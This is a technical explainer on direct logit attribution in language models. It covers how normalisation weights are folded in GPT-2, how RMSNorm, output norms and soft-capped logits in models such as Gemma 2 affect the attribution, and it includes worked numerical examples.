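# Direct logit attribution in language models with RMSNorm, extra normalisation layers and soft-capped logits

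## How direct logit attribution works on GPT-2

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a method for finding which parts of a language model raised or lowered the score of a particular output token. A model that has read "Why did the chicken cross the" should give a high score to " road" as the next token. DLA splits that score into a sum, with one number for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and a few for the input embeddings and constant terms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its output from its weights and internal activations. They often start an investigation with DLA because it takes a single run of the model and can narrow more than a hundred candidate components to a handful.

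Researchers developed the procedure on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. TransformerLens, a library that many of them use for this work, reflects that history, since Neel Nanda introduced it as a tool for "GPT-2 Style language models". GPT-2 is also the easiest model on which to see why the components' contributions add up to the logit.

### The final vector as a sum

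GPT-2 splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors have 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in the largest version. Their sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the model maintains at each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the final result.

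In GPT-2 small the stream runs through 12 blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately. Each sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream itself. A later sublayer can therefore delete something only by adding the negative of it, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some heads and neurons do this.

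The same paper showed how to divide an attention layer into its heads, the units that each look at earlier positions in their own way. In the usual description, the layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, in which each head's result is multiplied only by its own block. The 12 heads of a GPT-2 small attention layer therefore write to the stream independently. An MLP divides similarly into neurons. Each neuron writes a fixed vector, its row of the MLP's output matrix, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

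At the end of the last block, then, the residual vector at a given position is

x = e + p + (h₁ + … + h₁₄₄) + (m₁ + … + m₁₂) + b

Here e is the token embedding, p the position embedding, each h the output of one head and each m the output of one MLP, while b collects the constant bias vectors that the attention layers add. The sum has 159 terms. To separate out individual neurons, an analyst can replace the 12 MLP terms with 36,864 neuron terms, but must then move the MLPs' bias vectors into b. Each term is a component write, meaning the vector that a head, neuron, MLP or embedding adds to the stream.

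The model turns x into scores with the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. It normalises x, takes the dot product with uₜ, and the result is the logit zₜ, the raw score of token t. A last function, the softmax, converts all the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A dot product distributes over a sum. If the model took the dot product with x directly, each write's share of the logit would simply be its own dot product with uₜ, and there would be little more to explain. The complication is the normalisation.

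### Preparing the weights

GPT-2 normalises with LayerNorm. GPT-2 small contains 25 of these layers, two in each block and one before the unembedding, and all of them compute

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The vectors γ (the gain) and β (the bias) are parameters that the model learned in training. In code a tiny constant joins the variance under the square root, to rule out division by zero.

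Elhage and colleagues pointed out in an appendix that everything in this formula is a fixed linear operation except the division by σ, which depends on the input. The linear operations can be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices before the analysis begins. This step, known as weight folding, has two parts.

The analyst folds the mean subtraction into the earlier weights that write to the residual stream. Subtracting the mean from a vector removes its component along the all-ones direction. This operation is linear, so subtracting the mean from the finished sum gives the same result as subtracting it from every term before adding. The analyst therefore centres the token and position embeddings, the output matrices of the heads and MLPs, and their output biases, so that each adds only vectors with mean zero. The stream then has mean zero everywhere, and the subtraction inside LayerNorm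 has no effect. GPT-2's output doesn't change, because every part of the model that reads from the stream does so through a LayerNorm, which would have removed the mean anyway.

The gain and bias go forwards, into the next matrix. TransformerLens's explanatory notes, *further comments*, set out the algebra. Write n for the vector after centring and division by σ, and suppose the next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias B. Then

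(γ ⊙ n + β) W + B = n (diag(γ) W) + (β W + B)

To fold the gain γ and bias β of a normalisation layer into the next matrix W, the analyst scales each row of W by the matching entry of γ, adds βW to the old bias, and drops γ and β from the layer. For the final LayerNorm, the next matrix is the unembedding, so each token vector uₜ becomes γ ⊙ uₜ, and each token gains a bias β · uₜ that is the same for every prompt. GPT-2 has no output bias, so folding creates one. As nostalgebraist (2020) describes in *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 also uses one matrix both to embed the input tokens and to produce the output scores, so the analyst needs a separate copy of that matrix before changing it for one of the two uses.

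The notes also describe an optional step in which the library removes any part of the reading weights that lies along the all-ones direction. That part adds nothing to the product with n, because n has mean zero. Apart from rounding error, these steps together leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

That leaves σ, the normalisation scale. The analyst runs the model on the prompt, records σ at the position of interest and then treats it as a constant, called the frozen scale. Elhage and colleagues justified this by noting that σ is a single number, and that multiplying by a number commutes with every linear operation in a path from a component to the output. Fixing σ makes the final LayerNorm linear, which attribution requires. However, the analysis then ignores how σ would have changed if a component had written something else. The resulting error can be seen in individual heads of GPT-2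 small, and the post *transformers don't need layernorm at inference time* reports that it disappears in versions of the model without LayerNorm.

DLA holds σ constant at its value from the run being analysed, and only when calculating the attributions, so the model itself is unchanged. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) made a more drastic change by replacing σ in the model with an average over several prompts. Doing this in all the LayerNorms of GPT-2 small at once broke the model beyond repair, and he could remove the layers only gradually, with further training along the way.

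### The formula

The contribution of a component write c to the logit of token t is

DLAₜ(c) = (c − mean(c)) · (γ ⊙ uₜ) / σ

If the analyst has already centred the writers, mean(c) is zero and the formula reduces to a dot product and a division. The centred writes sum to x − μ, so their contributions add up to (x − μ) · (γ ⊙ uₜ) / σ. Adding the constant β · uₜ gives uₜ · LayerNorm(x), which is exactly the logit for any prompt and token.

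Bias terms enter this sum in two places. The sublayers write their bias vectors to the residual stream, so σ divides them along with everything else there. The final LayerNorm adds β after that division, which contributes the constant β · uₜ to the logit. If the total falls slightly short of the logit, one of these bias terms may be missing.

A toy model with a residual stream of four entries shows the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding writes (1, 1, 0, 2), a head writes (2, 0, 0, −2) and an MLP writes (0, 2, −1, −1). The three vectors sum to (3, 3, −1, −1), which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Let the folded unembedding vectors be (2, 1, 0, −1) for token A and (1, 1, 1, −1) for token B, with constants of 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

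| Source | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Head | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Running the toy model forwards gives the same totals. The normalised vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), its dot product with A's vector is 4, and adding the constant gives a logit of 4.5.

TransformerLens follows these steps in the same order. Its source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026) looks up the chosen token's direction in the unembedding, centres the writes if the model uses LayerNorm, divides them by the scale it stored during the run, and takes the dot products. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) starts its own attribution method from a nearly identical expression. That expression has no separate term for the mean of c, so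 it matches the formula above once the writes are centred. It also subtracts an average from the unembedding vector, and the next part explains why.

DLA measures only the direct effect of a write to the residual stream on the logits, through the unembedding, and ignores every other effect of the write. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides an example from GPT-2 small. It examines sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something to the other person, so that the next word should be "Mary". One group of heads, the Name Movers, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output. Another group, the S-Inhibition heads, steers the Name Movers' attention away from "John". The S-Inhibition heads therefore influence the answer by changing what the Name Movers attend to, and DLA attributes this indirect effect to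 the Name Movers.

The token embedding has the simplest direct path to the logits of anything written to the residual stream. It doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so on its own it can only express which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack". In a model with no layers, this path would have to represent all the statistics of token pairs. In a deeper model, other components represent some of them, and the embedding's direct contribution covers the rest.

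### Why analysts compare logits

A single logit is awkward to explain because the softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. Adding k to every logit multiplies each exponential in the formula for P(t) by exp(k), in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels. A component that adds 5 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary will therefore have a DLA of 5 for " road" but no effect on the model's predictions.

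The common remedy is to attribute the difference between two logits. Any shared constant drops out, and the difference has a meaning of its own, since

zₐ − z_b = log( P(a) / P(b) )

is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. Because DLA is linear, the contribution to the difference is the difference of the contributions. In the toy model the head adds 3 to the logit of A, which looks like two thirds of the total, yet it adds 2 to the logit of B as well. Its contribution to the model's preference for A over B is 1 out of 2.5.

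Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small in this way. Over 100,000 of their sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to words other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores. The logit difference can therefore help explain how the model picks between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name at all, since a component that raises both names equally scores zero. TransformerLens's source code includes a warning that the choice of tokens is both important and difficult, and advice to look at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary too.

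Where no natural rival token exists, analysts centre the logits over the vocabulary by subtracting the average unembedding vector from every uₜ. This removes the arbitrary constant, so each contribution measures how far a write raises token t above the average token. TransformerLens does this when it prepares the weights. According to its documentation, *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, the logits change but the log probabilities stay the same. Chen and colleagues say that a centred contribution measures how much a component raises the token's probability, which is a little too strong because the softmax gives likely rivals far more weight than a plain average does. If a head adds 2 to the target, 5 to the leading rival and close to nothing to the vocabulary on average, the target's centred contribution is about +2, but its probability may well fall.

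### DLA on a real task

The Name Mover heads show how the method is used and how loosely its first users applied it. To find them, Wang and colleagues used an intervention called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, let the change travel only along chosen routes, and measured the effect on the logit difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 strongly supported the correct name, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 worked against it. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

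They then projected those heads' outputs onto the unembedding to learn what the heads were writing. For each head, they plotted the dot product of its output with a name's unembedding vector against the head's attention to that name. The correlation was above 0.81 across 500 samples, so a Name Mover tended to write more in a name's direction when it attended more to that name. They also tested the heads' weights directly, by computing what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

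Wang and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their dot products left out the final LayerNorm and so weren't properly scaled. They had tried ways of approximating it, which were complicated and produced similar plots. Leaving out σ doesn't change how heads rank within one prompt, since it would divide all their contributions by the same number. But σ varies between prompts, and the unscaled products are not in units of logits. The projections also measure something slightly different from the path-patching results, because Wang and colleagues counted routes through later MLPs as direct, whereas DLA credits those MLPs with whatever they write.

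### The logit lens and the history of the method

The logit lens, a method closely related to DLA, treats an intermediate residual vector as if it were the final one, applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to see which tokens score highest. It shows the running total of all writes up to a given depth, while DLA shows one write at a time. In TransformerLens's example, on a very small model trained on children's stories, " road" starts at rank 4,442 before the first block, moves up and down on the way, and finishes at rank 6. The lens also recomputes σ from each intermediate vector, whereas DLA divides every write by the σ of the final one. As a result, the change in a token's lens score across a block generally doesn't equal that block's DLA. The two would be equal if both methods used the final σ.

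The logit lens came before DLA. *interpreting GPT*, which a pseudonymous author posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020, showed that the intermediate layers of GPT-2 often yield sensible guesses at the next token well before the final layer. The post used vectors after normalisation but before the learned gain and bias, a shortcut that proper folding avoids. In May 2021 the author added a notebook that looked at what the attention and MLP sublayers each contributed, which is close to DLA. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

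Elhage and colleagues supplied the theory at the end of 2021. They said they started from the same observation as the logit lens but decided that the residual stream is not the fundamental object to study. Because the stream is a sum, they multiplied out the weights and asked how each term connects to the logits. They used toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and set LayerNorm aside for most of the paper. A year later, Wang and colleagues applied the projections to a task in a real pretrained model. Chen and colleagues trace DLA to the 2020 post alone, while Heimersheim cites all three works and treats "logit lens" and "direct logit attribution" as two names for one technique. Their shared origin explains why the two are treated as one, but they can give different answers on a model where the scale changes a good deal from layer to layer.

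### What the procedure takes for granted

The exact sum on GPT-2 depends on architectural features that many later models no longer use. Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of openly available models, differs from GPT-2 on every point that follows.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream, so centring the weights that write to the stream doesn't change the model's output. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The mean therefore affects the logits, and centring those weights would change the output.

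GPT-2 normalises the input to each sublayer and adds the sublayer's output to the residual stream unchanged. Chen and colleagues state that their method assumes this design, known as pre-norm. Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. This extra normalisation has its own scale, which depends on the input, so the vector that a head's output matrix produces is changed before it reaches the stream.

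GPT-2 applies the softmax directly to the logits from the unembedding. Gemma 2 first passes each logit through a soft cap, a nonlinear function that limits its size. Contributions computed with the formula above therefore add up to the logit before the cap, while the probabilities depend on the logit after it.

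## Finding where a model normalises and caps

Before attributing an unfamiliar model's outputs, an analyst should read its forward pass, the code that turns a prompt into logits. The order of operations in this code determines which contributions add up, and to what. A technical report usually lists the operations, but it may not give their order and can omit a cap. The code and the configuration file that accompanies the checkpoint (the saved set of trained weights) are more reliable.

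For each operation between a component and the logits, the analyst needs to know whether applying it to each term of a sum and adding the results gives the same output as applying it to the whole sum. This holds for linear operations, and for a normalisation layer once the analyst freezes its scale. It does not hold for a soft cap or a softmax, because both are nonlinear.

### Four places to put a normalisation

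Here x is the residual stream before a sublayer, x′ is the stream after it, F is the sublayer and N is a normalisation layer. Language models have used four arrangements.

| Placement | Update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the addition (post-norm) | x′ = N(x + F(x)) | The original transformer |
| Input only (pre-norm) | x′ = x + F(N(x)) | GPT-2, Llama 3 |
| Input and output | x′ = x + N₂(F(N₁(x))) | Gemma 2 |
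| Output only | x′ = x + N(F(x)) | OLMo 2 |

The original 2017 transformer normalises the residual stream, so each normalisation rescales everything that earlier components added to it. In a model with 12 blocks, the output of the first attention layer passes through 24 normalisations before it reaches the unembedding. An analyst could still obtain an exact sum by freezing the scales, but the result would depend on 24 frozen scales instead of one.

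Designers of deep language models have largely given up this placement because it makes training fragile. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, 2026) studied 48-layer models in which the vectors at different token positions became nearly identical. They traced this to two causes. Early in training, attention acts much like an average over the preceding tokens, which makes positions resemble each other. Later, the normalisations on the stream shrink the training signal before it reaches the early layers, so it can't correct the problem.

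In the other three arrangements, nothing normalises the stream between blocks, so a vector added to it stays unchanged until the final normalisation. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, however, a head's component write is its output after the output norm has been applied (the later section on output norms shows how to divide the normalised output among the heads). OLMo 2 also omits the input norm, so its sublayers read the raw stream.

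The names for these placements are inconsistent. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists both "pre-norm" and "post-norm" among its model's features, but its post-norm acts on the sublayer's output and has little in common with the original transformer's post-norm. Others call the Gemma 2 arrangement "Peri-LN" (from the Greek for "around") or "sandwich norm", a name that *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) credits to work from 2021. Lecture slides by Cheng Tan call it "double norm", put the Grok models in the same group, and describe OLMo 2 as normalising only the output.

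Published lists can also be wrong about individual models. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes OLMo 2 among models that normalise both input and output, which contradicts the slides. A model can also mix placements. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* also tests a hybrid with pre-norm attention layers and post-norm MLPs, so an analyst should check both sublayers of a block.

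### The Gemma 2 forward pass

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with 26, 42 and 46 blocks. The implementation in MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models, shows the order of operations in a block. The table traces one token position from the embedding to the probabilities.

| Step | Operation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Look up the token's vector and multiply it by a constant | Linear |
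| Attention 1 | RMSNorm on a copy of the stream | Linear once the scale is frozen |
| Attention 2 | Compute queries, keys and values, and rotate queries and keys according to position | Linear |
| Attention 3 | Take dot products of queries with keys to get attention scores | Nonlinear |
| Attention 4 | Cap each score at ±50 | Nonlinear |
| Attention 5 | Apply a softmax to get attention weights | Nonlinear |
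| Attention 6 | Average the values with these weights and multiply by the output matrix | Linear once the weights are frozen |
| Attention 7 | RMSNorm on the attention layer's output | Linear once the scale is frozen |
| Attention 8 | Add the result to the stream | Linear |
| MLP 1 | RMSNorm on a copy of the stream | Linear once the scale is frozen |
| MLP 2 | Compute the neurons' activations | Nonlinear |
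| MLP 3 | Multiply by the output matrix | Linear |
| MLP 4 | RMSNorm on the MLP's output | Linear once the scale is frozen |
| MLP 5 | Add the result to the stream | Linear |
| Output 1 | Final RMSNorm | Linear once the scale is frozen |
| Output 2 | Multiply by the unembedding | Linear |
| Output 3 | Cap each logit at ±30 | Nonlinear |
| Output 4 | Apply a softmax to get probabilities | Nonlinear |

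The dot products in the third attention step count as nonlinear because the query and the key both depend on the model's input. The MLP is also nonlinear, because it computes two sets of values from the same vector, passes one through a curved activation function and multiplies the two together.

Both caps use the same function,

capped = c × tanh(raw / c)

with c = 50 for the attention scores and c = 30 for the final logits. The function barely changes small values and flattens large ones. With a cap of 30, a raw logit of 10 becomes 9.6, and a raw logit of 60 becomes 28.9. Large values do occur, since in tests on Gemma 2 *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found raw logits for the competing answers at a median of 1.4 times the cap, measured halfway between two of the model's internal states.

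The smallest Gemma 2 model has 105 RMSNorms, four in each of its 26 blocks and one at the end. Most of them don't matter for direct logit attribution (DLA), because the output of a head or an MLP neuron passes through only two on its direct path to the logits, the one at the end of its own attention or MLP layer and the final one. The final cap then applies to the logits. DLA takes the observed attention weights as given, so the earlier cap of 50 on attention scores matters only when the analyst asks why a head attended where it did.

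The constant in the embedding step is easy to miss. A copy of the Gemma 2 code on Hugging Face multiplies the embeddings by the square root of the stream's width before the first block. The smallest model has a width of 2,304, so its factor is 48. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding but applies the factor only to the embeddings. An analyst who takes the embedding's write straight from that matrix will therefore underestimate it, by a factor of 48 in the smallest model. According to a comment in the code, low-precision arithmetic can also round the constant, for example from 55.4256 to 55.5. Recording the vector that enters the first block is safer than recomputing it.

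### Why designers normalise outputs

The *Gemma 2* report gives "to stabilize training" as its only reason for normalising both inputs and outputs, and none of its published ablations test the choice. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, comparing models trained with normalisation layers in different places.

Kim and colleagues point out that a pre-norm model doesn't limit the size of a sublayer's output. Each attention layer or MLP adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays. This is harmless at the start of training, when the variance of the stream's entries rises roughly in proportion to depth. The outputs grow as training proceeds, and Kim and colleagues found that the variance then rose exponentially with depth. Very large values can overflow the number formats used in training and produce very large weight updates.

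An output norm fixes the size of each addition, apart from the learned gain. If the normalised output has a roughly constant variance β₀, then

Var(x′) ≈ Var(x) + β₀

and the variance grows by the same amount at every sublayer, so linearly with depth. When Kim and colleagues passed 1,000 samples of text through their trained models, the stream grew far more moderately with output norms than without them.

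The formula holds only if each addition is unrelated to what the stream already contains. If every sublayer wrote in the same direction, the lengths of the vectors would add up, and the variance would grow with the square of the depth. Kan and colleagues prove that this is the worst case with output norms, where the average size of the entries grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, they could prove only an exponential upper bound. That bound doesn't show that exponential growth happens, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

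Kim and colleagues also explain why training becomes steadier. In a pre-norm model, the gradient for the MLP's output matrix (which determines how training changes the matrix) grows in proportion to the activations that feed the matrix. With an output norm, the upper limit on the gradient is proportional to those activations divided by the size of the MLP's output. Large activations tend to produce a large output, so the two roughly cancel. The derivation covers only a simplified final layer, but the training runs are consistent with it.

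Those runs used three model sizes, measured without embedding parameters, with 30 billion tokens of text and five random seeds for each size. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of common-sense and science questions.

| Parameters | Pre-norm runs that diverged | Pre-norm score | Score with input and output norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 2 of 5 | 49.69 | 51.57 |
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 5 | 53.71 | 56.55 |
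| 3.2 billion | 3 of 5 | 56.69 | 58.56 |

None of the 15 runs with input and output norms diverged. The averages leave out the failed runs, so the pre-norm score at the largest size comes from only two models, and the table understates the difference in reliability. Kim and colleagues trained both designs at the learning rate that worked best for pre-norm, which makes the comparison more convincing. Its main limit is scale, because even the smallest Gemma 2 model trained on far more data, 2 trillion tokens.

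In another experiment, fixing the gain of every output norm at 1 still led to fewer sudden training spikes than pre-norm, although a learned gain gave slightly better results. The learned gains started near 1 and drifted apart with depth. This matters for attribution because each layer's gain still sets how strongly it writes, so output norms don't make all sublayers write vectors of equal length.

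Kim and colleagues also tested OLMo 2's arrangement, which performed about as well as norms on both sides, though slightly worse at the two smaller sizes. OLMo 2 partly compensates for the missing input norm with query-key normalisation, which normalises the queries and keys before their dot product. Its values and MLPs still take the unnormalised stream as input.

### Current open models

The table shows where models normalise and cap as of autumn 2026, with GPT-2 for comparison. The rows for Qwen3 and OLMo 3, and most of the "none" entries, come from general knowledge of the released models rather than a particular report, so an analyst should confirm them in the checkpoint's configuration.

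| Model | Placement | Norm type | Query-key norm | Attention cap | Final cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Input | LayerNorm | No | None | None |
| Llama 3 | Input | RMSNorm | No | None | None |
| Qwen3 | Input | RMSNorm | Yes | None | None |
| OLMo 2 | Output | RMSNorm | Yes | None | None |
| OLMo 3 | Output | RMSNorm | Yes | None | None |
| Gemma 2 | Input and output | RMSNorm | No | 50 | 30 |
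| Gemma 3 | Input and output | RMSNorm | Yes | None | None |
| Gemma 3n | Input and output | RMSNorm | Yes | None | 30 |
| Gemma 4 | Input and output | RMSNorm | Yes | None | 30 |

The Gemma rows show that models in the same family can normalise and cap differently. Gemma 3 kept Gemma 2's output norms, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also lists RMSNorms on Gemma 3's queries and keys. Gemma 3 dropped both of Gemma 2's caps, but the final cap returned in Gemma 3n, a version for phones and other small devices, and in Gemma 4.

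The architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers the norms on both sides of each sublayer and the query-key norm, but doesn't mention a cap. Meta's fairseq2 library sets the cap to 30 by default in its Gemma 4 configuration. The configuration of a model derived from Gemma 4 on Hugging Face has the same value and no entry for an attention cap. However, *Gemma4CausalLM model*, a page in the documentation for the Keras library, gives the default as "None". A checkpoint's settings can override a library's default, so the value should come from the checkpoint's own configuration.

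Searching the code for "softcap" can also mislead by turning up a cap that doesn't affect how the language model attends to text. Some Gemma 4 models accept sound, and an edited copy of the code on Hugging Face applies a tanh cap to attention scores inside the audio encoder. The same copy stores the gain of each RMSNorm directly, whereas Gemma 2 stores it as an offset from 1, which matters when folding weights.

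Gemma 4 adds a few complications of its own:

- The technical report describes a scalar multiplier at each block, which keeps activations within the range of a 16-bit number format. If the code applies it to the whole stream, it also rescales everything that earlier components wrote. The multiplier is a fixed number, so the sum stays exact, but the analyst must multiply each write by all the scalars that come after it.
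- The two smallest models have additional embeddings for every layer. These bring extra information about the token into each block, and a decomposition that includes only attention layers, MLPs and the initial embedding will come up short.
- MaxText's code for Gemma 4 normalises the attention values as well as the queries and keys. This doesn't affect the attribution of a head's output, but it adds a scale to freeze for anyone who traces that output back to earlier positions.

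Caps can also take other forms. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small pre-norm model that replaces the tanh with a shifted sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

capped = 23 × sigmoid((raw + 5) / 7.5)

The formula 23 × sigmoid((raw + 5) / 7.5) limits logits to between 0 and 23. A sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, so this equals 11.5 + 11.5 × tanh((raw + 5) / 15). Adding 11.5 to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but the shift by 5 does, because it moves the steepest part of the curve from a raw logit of 0 to −5. An analyst who found only the number 23 and assumed the Gemma formula would get every capped logit wrong.

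### The name post_attention_layernorm

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can run most released models, the name `post_attention_layernorm` has two meanings. In Llama and Qwen it is the input norm of the MLP, named for its position after the attention layer. In Gemma 2 it is the output norm of the attention layer, and the MLP has a separate input norm called `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. A copy of Gemma 2's inference code on Hugging Face defines both norms. OLMo 2 also uses `post_attention_layernorm` for an output norm, but its MLP has no input norm.

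Interpretability tools often refer to layers by these names. For instance, a set of stored activations from a Llama 3.2 model on Hugging Face labels its 16 recording points from `layers.0.post_attention_layernorm` to `layers.15.post_attention_layernorm`. On Llama, that layer outputs a normalised copy of the whole stream, which the MLP takes as input. On Gemma 2, the layer with the same name outputs the vector that attention adds to the stream. Both vectors have the width of the stream, so a script that records the wrong one raises no error.

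The mistake does more damage when a script changes weights. On Llama, the gain of this layer should be folded into the MLP's input matrices. A script that does the same on Gemma 2 moves the gain from the attention layer's output to the MLP's input, which changes what the model computes.

An analyst can test whether a model normalises the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The test subtracts the stream just before the addition from the stream just after it. On Gemma 2 the difference equals the output of `post_attention_layernorm`, apart from rounding, while on Llama it equals the attention layer's output.

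## Folding normalisation weights in RMSNorm models

After finding where a model normalises, an analyst folds the fixed parts of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weight matrices, as with GPT-2. Gemma 2 and most other recent models use RMSNorm, which has fewer parts than LayerNorm, so there is less to fold. But one of the GPT-2 steps, centring the weights that write to the residual stream, changes what an RMSNorm model computes.

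### RMSNorm and LayerNorm part by part

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, where r = √(mean(xᵢ²) + ε)

As in LayerNorm, ε is a tiny constant. Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm doesn't centre its input and has no bias, according to the layer's source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/rms_normalization.py* (2026).

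| Part | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Where it folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Yes | No | Into the earlier weights that write to the stream |
| Division by a scale | Standard deviation σ | Root mean square r | Nowhere, since it depends on the input |
| Gain γ | Yes | Yes | Into the next matrix |
| Bias β | Yes | Usually none | Into the next layer's bias |

The two scales differ only through the mean μ of the vector. Leaving out ε,

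r² = σ² + μ²

so they are equal when the mean is zero, and otherwise r is larger. This is why a LayerNorm model can become an RMSNorm model but not the reverse. After an analyst centres GPT-2's writing weights, its residual stream has mean zero everywhere, and each of its LayerNorms computes an RMSNorm plus a bias. The stream of a model trained with RMSNorm can have any mean, and the later layers have learned to work with it.

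### Folding the gain

Write n for x / r, the vector after division but before the gain, and suppose the next layer multiplies by a matrix W. Then

(γ ⊙ n) W = n (diag(γ) W)

for every possible n. The analyst can therefore multiply each row of W by the matching entry of γ, set the gain in the normalisation layer to 1, and get the same output from the model. This is the GPT-2 algebra without the bias terms.

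Every matrix that takes the normalised vector as input needs the same change. In a Gemma 2 block, the gain of the attention layer's input norm goes into the query, key and value matrices. The gain of the MLP's input norm goes into both matrices that compute the neurons' activations. The gains of Gemma 2's output norms can't be folded this way, because the outputs of those norms are added directly to the residual stream.

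At the end of the model, the next matrix is the unembedding. The raw logit of token t is

zₜ = (γ ⊙ x / r) · uₜ = x · (γ ⊙ uₜ) / r

For example, suppose the normalised stream is (1.4, 0.2), the gain is (2, 0.5) and the unembedding vector is (1, 2). Applying the gain to the stream gives (2.8, 0.1), and its dot product with (1, 2) is 3. Folding the gain into the unembedding vector instead gives (2, 1), and its dot product with (1.4, 0.2) is also 3.

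The contribution of a component write c to the raw logit is then

DLAₜ(c) = c · (γ ⊙ uₜ) / r

Unlike the GPT-2 formula, this one doesn't subtract the mean of c or add a constant β · uₜ at the end. Gemma 2's unembedding has no bias either, so the contributions of all the writes should add up to the raw logit. If they don't, the analyst has probably missed a write or used the wrong gain or scale.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs only this last fold. The analyst records what each component adds to the residual stream while the model runs, so the recorded vectors already include the effect of every earlier gain. Folding the input gains is useful for studying the weights themselves, for instance to find which directions in the stream activate a neuron.

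The equality is exact in algebra but only approximate on a computer, because of rounding. According to Modular's *rms_norm* documentation, Llama-style code converts the normalised vector to the output's number format before multiplying by the gain, while Gemma-style code multiplies first. Folding moves the multiplication into the weights, so the rounding happens at a different point again. The effect is small at 32-bit precision, but in the 16-bit formats that many checkpoints use, the folded weights lose accuracy when stored.

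### Why centring the writing weights fails

A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) describes centring as deleting the direction of the residual space in which all entries are equal. LayerNorm removes that direction, but RMSNorm keeps it, so it affects the output.

Suppose the final residual vector is (7, 1), with all gains equal to 1. Its mean is 4 and its root mean square is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, so RMSNorm turns it into (1.4, 0.2). Subtracting the mean from the original vector first gives (3, −3), which has a root mean square of 3, so RMSNorm turns it into (1, −1). Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C.

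| Calculation | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector, scale 5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Centred vector, scale kept at 5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Centred vector, scale recomputed as 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Centring the model changes its top prediction from C to A. Most of this change comes from the unembedding. C's unembedding vector points along the direction that centring removes, so C's logit depends entirely on the mean, and centring reduces it to zero.

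The change in scale also affects pairs of tokens whose logit difference doesn't depend on the mean. A's logit exceeds B's by 1.2 in the original model, and centring alone leaves that gap unchanged. But the centred vector has a smaller root mean square, so recomputing the scale widens the gap to 2. With LayerNorm, both (7, 1) and (3, −3) would have become (1, −1), so centring would have made no difference.

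The scale effect depends on how much of the stream lies along the deleted direction. If the mean accounts for a fraction f = μ² / r² of the vector's squared length, centring multiplies the root mean square by √(1 − f). This is a 40% drop in the example, where f is 0.64, but would be only 0.5% if f were 0.01. Centring can be unsafe even when f is small, because a later layer may depend strongly on the mean, and errors in early blocks change the input to every later block.

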